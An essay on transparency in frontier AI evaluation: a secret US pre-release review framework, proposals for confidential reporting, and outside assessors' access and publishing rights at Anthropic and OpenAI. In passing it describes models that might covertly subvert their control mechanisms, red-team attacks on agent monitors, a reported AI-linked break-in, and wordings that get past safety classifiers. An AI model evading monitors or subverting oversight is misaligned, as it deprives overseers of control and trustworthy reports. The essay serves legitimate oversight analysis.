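The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and for most of 2026 was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It too works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). According to Hatheway, the centre concentrates on national security risks such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and presents itself as industry's main point of contact in government, not as an independent evaluator.

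CAISI used to publish some of its findings, such as its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has since stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

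A developer that gives CAISSI a model can still say publicly that it did. But when the centre publishes nothing, customers can read only the developer's account of the test.

### The unpublished US framework

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The US government then started work on a separate system for reviewing powerful models before release. An early draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and President Trump declined to sign a later draft that allowed 90 days for it. The order he signed on 2 June makes the review voluntary and shortens the period to 30 days.

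Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide, after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", which the agencies help to choose. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the developer need not wait for the evaluators to finish. The order, as quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

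The process may be less voluntary in practice than in the text. *What Should Be Done*, a June opinion piece from Hyperdimensional, describes the result as licensing in all but name. It claims that the administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a few US companies at the government's request. It adds that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to win approval. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after the government had worked closely with the company, according to *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

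The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework, and a White House official told Axios that they met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that the framework should set out rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Officials discussed it with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini reported that day that the administration had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

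The results can be kept secret as well as the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's findings or say whether one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot test that description because it leaves out what the evaluators tried or found.

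#### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also wanted the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It sued four government bodies on 1 September to enforce the request. The government reached an agreement with the group that month but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

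Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the index that came with it. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege |
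| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Privilege, which covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming cleared trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law and confidential commercial information |

The government claims in the letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It cites the draft order as the record covering its legal authority. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found no court ruling on these grounds by early November.

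Outsiders can still learn from the index that the framework is only seven pages long, so much of the detail about how evaluators judge a model is presumably in other documents or not yet written. The 28 messages indicate that officials were clearing particular organisations for early access to a model more than a month before they finished the framework. The index does not show which developers took part or whether any model failed a test.

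The administration has meanwhile gone ahead with a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports deadlines for the accord in December 2026 and January 2027. The accord does not make the testing framework public.

If the invented developer submitted its model, federal evaluators might find within days that the true failure rate was 0.3%. They could tell the developer, and perhaps the trusted partners. But the developer could keep advertising 0.1%, and the order would not require anyone to correct the figure publicly.

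### Proposals for reporting to trusted actors

Under the existing laws, safety information goes mainly to the public or to government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending part of it to rival developers and independent experts as well, depending on who needs it. Details of training runs, computing power, data and planned uses would go only to government. Risk assessments, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would also go to other participating developers and to experts in universities and civil society who can keep the information secure.

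Some information is hard to sort. For example, a new method for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safeguard that rivals should know about, but it may also make the product better. Kolt and colleagues give worked examples for cybersecurity and biosecurity rather than defining a precise boundary. In their examples, a list of the data centres used for training would go only to government, while the results of attempts to break into the developer's systems would go to all three groups.

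Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. This rule would give companies a reason to join and stop others from benefiting without sharing anything. To make their commitment more credible, developers could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages as long as they participated in good faith.

Under the scheme, people with the skill to find the nine regraded answers would see the test results behind the 0.1% claim, along with the underlying code and data. Rivals would also have a motive to look. But Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from some reports to protect their reputations, and a rival cannot repeat a test without knowing whose model was tested. They would still give government the names, and they concede that readers can sometimes guess the developer from the kind of test.

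Belfield notes that giving commercially sensitive information directly to rivals can also raise concerns under competition law, which do not arise in the same way when a company publishes the information or gives it to a government. Companies could share only what is necessary, or pass the information through a third party or a government process.

Belfield also describes how a government could check reports it receives before a model exists. A developer would state how long training will take, how much computing power and data it will use, and how capable it expects the model to be. These quantities are related in known ways, so an official could question a company that reports an enormous training run but predicts a modest model. The developer would also name the outside testers it has hired and say how many weeks they will have. After release, officials could compare that plan with what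 happened.

Both proposals depend on the people who receive the reports. Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs to be able to keep secrets, understand the technical material, act on what it learns, and remain impartial. The European Commission now has legal power to act on the reports. CAISSI has neither regulatory power nor a large budget, and its informal reporting line to the White House leaves its independence in doubt.

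Misreporting is harder to deal with, because a developer can send trusted recipients a false report as easily as it can publish one. Kolt and colleagues recommend legal penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors approved by regulators to help detect it. They also warn that a company required to disclose every test result may run fewer demanding tests. To address this, they propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal liability arising from its participation. Legislators would have to draft that protection narrowly, so that it covers the developer that reports nine harmful answers but not the one that has them regraded.

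## Outside auditors and their right to publish

An outside auditor can examine a developer's confidential evidence, as officials do, and then publish a conclusion. Readers cannot see the evidence, so they need to know how much of it the auditor saw and who decided what to publish. Suppose an auditor of the invented developer finds that a manager had nine harmful answers regraded. Some of the terms that developers agreed to in 2026 would let the auditor publish this. Others would require the developer's permission, and readers might never learn that the developer had refused it.

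### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of private auditors for frontier developers. Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. The new paper defines frontier AI auditing as a rigorous third-party check of developers' safety and security claims. Auditors also judge a company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information".

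An auditor who compares a company with its own safety policy, the law and the industry's best practice can criticise it for a danger even if the company has made no claim about that danger in its public log. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, and would include models that the company uses only internally.

Audits differ in how much they prove, so the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

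| Level | What the auditor relies on | Place in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice in January 2026, and a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less of the company's word, and a broader view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
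| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the invented developer could regrade the 3,000 answers it received and rule out grading errors in them, but it could not tell whether someone had removed the worst answers first. At AAL-2, the auditor could look for missing answers in the records of the test run and question the graders. A developer that had doctored the records and coached its staff might still deceive the auditor. Only an AAL-4 audit would rule that out, and nobody can yet perform one.

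Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The public might get a summary or a redacted version, while the company's board, executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report.

### An auditor of the auditors

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. To make this harder, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms. People who move between developers and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period.

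They also propose a nonprofit to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American nonprofit that inspects the accountants of listed companies. The government would give final approval to the new body's standards, and the body could penalize a bad auditor, for example by revoking its accreditation. If it could also inspect the files behind finished audits, as the accounting board does, it might find the nine regraded answers in an auditor's notes after the auditor had dropped them from the report under pressure. Readers would not need to see the notes, but they would have to trust the new body.

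Strict independence rules may be hard to apply in such a small field. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom says there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on system safety, says in the same piece that people with enough expertise will probably have had some contact with those they assess. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer could leave too few people able to do the work.

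### METR's reviews from outside

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was reviewing confidential evidence before any developer let it work on site. For a pilot review of Anthropic's account of sabotage risk, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this material. Anthropic later gave METR (2026) the unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The published review covers Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument, since a reviewer who has read the hidden passages can tell the public whether they matter.

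This help extends only to passages that somebody wrote and then removed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concerns a report with no redactions on which Anthropic had asked METR to comment. The report still relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic summarised but did not publish. METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate. Readers of the review know that unpublished evidence exists, but have no outside opinion on whether the summaries omitted anything unfavourable.

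OpenAI kept tighter control over a report in June, when METR (2026) evaluated its model GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post, which METR disclosed at the start of the post. The disclosure is useful, but readers of any report published under such a rule can't tell whether the company would have approved one with worse findings.

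Some unfavourable findings do reach the public. METR's list of posts includes two three-week exercises in which testers attacked the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI that METR reported in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. The companies evidently allow some bad news to be published, but the list cannot show how much they have refused.

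### The Hugging Face investigation

The three outside researchers who investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have had to write their report from the less complete set.

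Even six days left too much material for three people to read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers cautioned in their report that they had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators could therefore have missed an unfavourable fact even if nobody at OpenAI withheld it.

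METR and Redwood accepted OpenAI's redactions and adjusted the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing the company's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been lost. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they told readers that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

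Readers can allow for a redaction that auditors disclose, but they can't easily allow for a sentence that an auditor softened to keep the developer's goodwill, because it looks like any other. Even with a right to publish, auditors still face pressure to soften their findings if the developer can choose someone else next time.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

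Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

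The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would also mean that a company observer was present when an employee had something awkward to tell the evaluators. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so if they adopted the ban on working at two labs, it presumably applies to individuals rather than whole organisations.

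Evaluators have their own procedures to prevent leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts access to the strictest level even among its own staff. It nevertheless disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models; in the other, they probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

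Better security would not settle every disagreement, because a trade secret can also be the evidence for a risk. For instance, a developer may want to keep secret how it rewards a model during training, while an auditor needs to describe those rewards to explain why the model learned to deceive. If the developer removes the explanation, the auditor can still publish the conclusion, but readers have to take it on trust.

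Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. The signatories can enforce these conditions only by refusing to work with a company that rejects them.

### Anthropic's three tiers

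Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a system with three tiers of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

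METR is the only evaluator in the third tier so far. Six of its staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models follow their developers' intentions.

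Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which UA.News lists as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, without revealing the material itself. If METR were assessing the invented developer on these terms, it could publish the regrading of the nine answers. If the developer removed the regrading by wrongly claiming it was privileged, METR could say that the developer had removed something relevant to the 0.1% claim and that METR disputed the reason.

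These rights help less with evidence METR never receives. The same three categories are off limits to METR's staff, so a company could have its lawyers run the inquiry into an incident and claim privilege for the result. METR could object publicly only if it knew the inquiry existed, and free contact with employees makes it more likely to find out.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike those banks, which do not choose their inspectors, Anthropic chose METR.

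SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has much weaker rights. As a first-tier evaluator, it is checking the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic refused to approve the review, people who knew about the project might notice that none had appeared, but they could not tell a refusal from a delay. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

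### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors and set out protocols on matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the announcement and the assessors' statements, and most of the terms below come from those quotations.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
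|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run, access and resources |
| Transluce | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
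| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

A second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems, still depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope. OpenAI acknowledges that the first assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October.

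#### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will assess four claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the behaviour at issue as attempts by models to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them or their successors. The claims are that:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
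4. Safeguards could detect the reasoning behind it.

Some of these claims are easier to refute than others. One well-documented attempt would disprove the third, and one success by a skilled tester would disprove the second. Apollo could test the first by looking for training tasks on which models earned more reward by evading oversight. The fourth is harder to test because Apollo might also miss subversion that left no trace in a model's reasoning. Testers could induce a model to misbehave and check whether its recorded reasoning reveals the attempt, but they would then have to argue that the induced case resembles a spontaneous one.

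OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it could not assess. A reader should therefore be able to tell when evidence is missing, and may learn that it bears on one of the four claims.

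#### What employees say

Apollo can publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's employees only if it establishes the information independently or OpenAI provides a company confirmation, a formal statement that the information is correct. OpenAI calls this an "attestation", but it does not involve hardware signatures. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

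Suppose the invented developer had agreed to the same rule, and a grader told the assessor about the nine altered answers. If the assessor found the original grades in the test records, it could publish the finding without the developer's confirmation. If someone had deleted them, the assessor would have to ask the developer to confirm the grader's account. If the developer refused, the assessor could report that it had declined to confirm a statement relevant to the 0.1% claim. Readers would know that something was in dispute, but not that it concerned nine harmful answers.

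There is a case for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it also tells the company what its staff are saying to outsiders. The company also controls who may talk. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, even if the employee approaches Apollo. A grader who wanted to report a manager in confidence might therefore say nothing, and Apollo would then have no refusal that it could disclose.

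OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with their staff.

#### Transluce and the internal models

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw written reasoning. It can also examine selected evaluations, safety case documents and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to approve requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

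Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results on internal-only models. Readers know about the ban, so they know such results may exist, but they cannot tell whether the results were good or bad because the ban applies to both.

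The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee. Transluce can also bring disputes over access and redactions to the committee. The committee could act on a bad result for an internal model, even though Transluce could not publish that result.

#### Employee-like access

OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Zvi says none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main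 job.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad answered that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims. The company also noted that embedded assessment has no standards yet, and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Despite his criticism, Zvi welcomes the pilots as a voluntary step by OpenAI.

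GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months before the agreements, recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. A fixed schedule would help readers notice suppression, because they could see when a report was missing. Readers have no such schedule to check when an assessor publishes once at the end of a pilot.

### The three dismissed researchers

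OpenAI had meanwhile dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. A developer has reason to enforce rules on sharing, because it is more likely to give outsiders sensitive material if it can trust its own staff to follow them.

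All three researchers criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at the company. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

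OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules, while they criticise what those rules allow outsiders to discover. Both could be right. Zvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage other employees from speaking to assessors. If they do, some unfavourable facts will stay hidden even if OpenAI redacts nothing, and a published account of redactions will not show that they are missing.

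### Who pays

In financial auditing, the company under audit usually pays the auditor, who may hesitate to risk losing a client. Brundage and colleagues want the AI industry to urgently explore other payment models. Several current evaluators already refuse fees. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

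METR does not take payment from AI companies or their employees, and it raised funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. But in a report that NPR quotes, it disclosed that it uses AI products without paying for all the computing power, and that this and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Some people on the project in question also had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Readers who know about these ties can take them into account, but they cannot tell which sentences in the report, if any, would have been harsher without them.

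Two other evaluators have more direct commercial links. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. Zvi relays a report by The Information that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. He takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, but thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like contracting.

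Time can matter as much as money. SecureBio agreed to five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model and received four, after reducing the scope of its work. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators report their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Readers who know that the evaluator had four days can give a clean result less weight, because the evaluator may have run out of time to find a problem.

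Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### The White House Accord and the audit bills

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September. The one-page document includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. Trump has called it "morally binding", but Reuters notes that the document does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could apparently keep this promise by hiring an evaluator and never letting it publish.

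In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. The article also reports that California had just sued the company. The state's Attorney General alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that its contracts with evaluators would keep confidential, but only after the state has found enough evidence to bring a case.

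The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. In mid-September, while the bill was still pending, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supported parts of it. OpenAI had not previously backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

At the state level, Illinois SB 315 and California SB 813 and AB 1405 also address outside assessment. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and created a way to report their misconduct.

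A legal mandate can stop a developer from skipping an audit, but it does not make the audit informative. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Legislators would also have to decide who receives the full report, who may redact it, and whether the auditor may say publicly that something is missing. These decisions matter more where certification protects a developer in court, as in the original SB 813, because the developer then has another reason to seek a lenient certifier and withhold an unfavourable draft.

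## The arguments for secrecy and for publication

The people who write rules for AI audits have to decide what the public may see. There are good arguments for secrecy and for publication, but most apply to only part of an assessor's evidence. An attack method, a failure rate and the name of an employee who reported a problem need different treatment, so a rule that hides or releases all three will be wrong for at least one.

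### Reasons to keep evidence confidential

Publishing evidence helps an attacker if it contains something the attacker does not know and can use before anyone fixes the weakness. A wording that gets intrusion code past version 7 of the invented developer's classifier meets both conditions until the developer blocks it. After that it is less dangerous, although a variant might still work on another company's model. For such weaknesses, the risk of helping attackers usually justifies delaying publication, not keeping the evidence secret permanently. This reasoning does not extend to a recipe for a pathogen, because no software update makes it useless.

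A failure rate gives an attacker much less than the successful requests themselves would. Someone who learns that 0.3% of requests succeed still does not know which ones, and could have estimated the rate by sending a few thousand requests. A comparison between products is riskier because it can direct attackers to the weakest one. An assessor can reduce that risk by giving the developer a few weeks to fix the problem before publishing the comparison.

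The trade-secret argument applies to information that rivals could use to build or run a better product, such as details of how a developer rewards a model during training. Disclosing a model's true failure rate might help rivals win sales from the developer, which is a real loss, but it would not reveal the developer's technology or help rivals' engineers. An opinion column in the Financial Express distinguishes between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment.

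Developers can also train a model on test questions they have seen, which is one reason the UK's AI Security Institute keeps its methods confidential. If the invented developer trained its model to refuse 3,000 published requests, repeating the test might find no failures even though the rate for other requests was still 0.3%. A new set of 3,000 requests written by the same rule would produce nine failures on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 8,000. The assessor therefore has to hide the next set of questions, but not the rule for writing them. If the assessor sends hidden questions through the API, they reach the developer's servers and do not stay secret for long.

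Raw evidence can mislead people who lack the training to read it. For example, a transcript may contain code that looks dangerous but does not run. This risk is a reason to publish an expert's interpretation alongside the evidence. It would be a reason to withhold the evidence only if nobody outside the process could read it properly, but many people outside AI companies and governments can judge whether code works.

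Employees may say more in private because they fear dismissal. This argument holds only if they know something that the written records do not show and whoever hears it can act on it. It justifies withholding their names, but not everything they said. A company's candour is harder to protect. Kolt and colleagues warn that a company may run fewer demanding tests if it has to disclose every result. But if the company's name were removed, customers could not tell which product had the problem.

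### Reasons to publish

Outsiders can catch errors that an assessor misses, provided they have the skill, the evidence and a reason to look. Suppose an assessor has a 60% chance of catching an error. If ten outsiders also read the evidence, and each has an independent 10% chance of catching it, the chance that everyone misses it falls from 40% to 14%. The benefit is smaller if the readers share the same blind spots, and it disappears if nobody reads what the assessor publishes. The published evidence must also reveal the error. Readers who see only the final grades for the 3,000 answers cannot discover that a manager changed nine of the grades.

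Secrecy can also protect an incompetent assessor or a captured one, which serves the company it is supposed to check. Suppose a good assessor passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, so a pass is nine times as likely for a safe model. A captured assessor passes everything, so its verdict gives no information about safety. If readers cannot tell which kind they are dealing with and consider both equally likely, they should expect 95% of safe models and 55% of unsafe ones to pass. A pass is then only 1.7 times as likely for a safe model, and the good assessor's work has lost most of its value. The good assessor could regain some of that value by publishing its criteria and the number of models it has failed, which would not normally help an attacker.

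A public record can help people hold a developer liable for harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies' secrecy makes it hard to verify their safety claims or establish who is liable when something goes wrong. American courts judge negligence by which precautions are reasonable, even if few companies take them. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of the duty of care, although going without one was common, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Someone making a similar case against an AI developer would need to know which safeguards were available and what they cost. Published accounts of other developers' safeguards could supply some of that information.

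However, a court can order a company to produce confidential records, so liability depends more on whether the records exist than on whether they are public. Publication matters earlier, when an injured person is deciding whether they have a case. Kierans and colleagues also think good documentation reduces a careful developer's liability, and cite research in the nuclear industry that involved judges, attorneys and insurers. This would not reassure the invented developer, whose records would show that it knew about the nine harmful answers.

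Publication also lets customers compare products, but only if developers report results from similar tests. Customers cannot tell which model is safer if one developer reports a failure rate of 0.1% for single English requests and another reports 0.3% for long conversations.

### The Cato Institute and Semafor on the US framework

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises the US government for not publishing its framework for testing frontier models. It argues that evaluations are meant to build trust by giving the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. It adds that if a model later goes wrong, a business using it should be able to tell whether the cause was its own poor setup or a fault that nobody could have foreseen.

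The institute argues that a secret framework cannot provide this. Independent scholars cannot check whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound, and people may suspect that a company won approval through political connections. An unfavourable decision raises the same suspicion, and the institute cites the export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as an example. It also asks whether a developer could still be liable for damage if the government had approved its model despite a false safety claim. It accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the evaluation criteria or the definition of a covered model.

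Semafor agrees that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and notes that governments do not use secret methods to approve drugs or test car safety. But it doubts that officials are concealing a finished method, because there "isn't a ball to hide yet". It compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research. Because the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government does, Semafor argues, the framework's real use is to give officials early notice of coming developments. Those could include offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which officials would want to keep private anyway.

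The two disagree mainly about what the review is for. A review meant to warn officials can succeed without publishing anything, so the Cato Institute goes too far when it says that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than having no framework. But such a review gives the public no assurance, and a developer should not cite its participation as evidence that its model is safe.

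The Cato Institute has the better case on whether to publish the criteria. Outside criticism is most useful while officials can still easily change them, so the method's immaturity is a weak reason for secrecy, though Semafor may be right that it is immature, since the framework is only seven pages long. Officials could mark the draft as provisional to reduce the risk that buyers mistake it for a safety standard. The argument about cyber capabilities is stronger, but it applies to the test tasks and the weaknesses that evaluators find, not to the definition of a covered model.

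### What an assessor has to hide

Most of these disputes become easier once the assessor considers each piece of evidence separately:

| Evidence | What readers could do with it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A wording that gets past the classifier | Attack the model | Hide it at least until the developer has fixed the weakness |
| Questions for the next test | Train the model to pass | Hide them until after the test |
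| The developer's training method | Copy it | Hide it, but describe it in general terms |
| The name of an employee who reported a problem | Retaliate | Hide it |
| The criteria and thresholds | Judge whether the test was demanding enough | Publish them |
| The verdict and the failure rate | Decide whether to rely on the model | Publish them, after a short delay if the weakness remains |
| The fact that the assessor removed something, and why | Allow for the missing evidence | Publish it |

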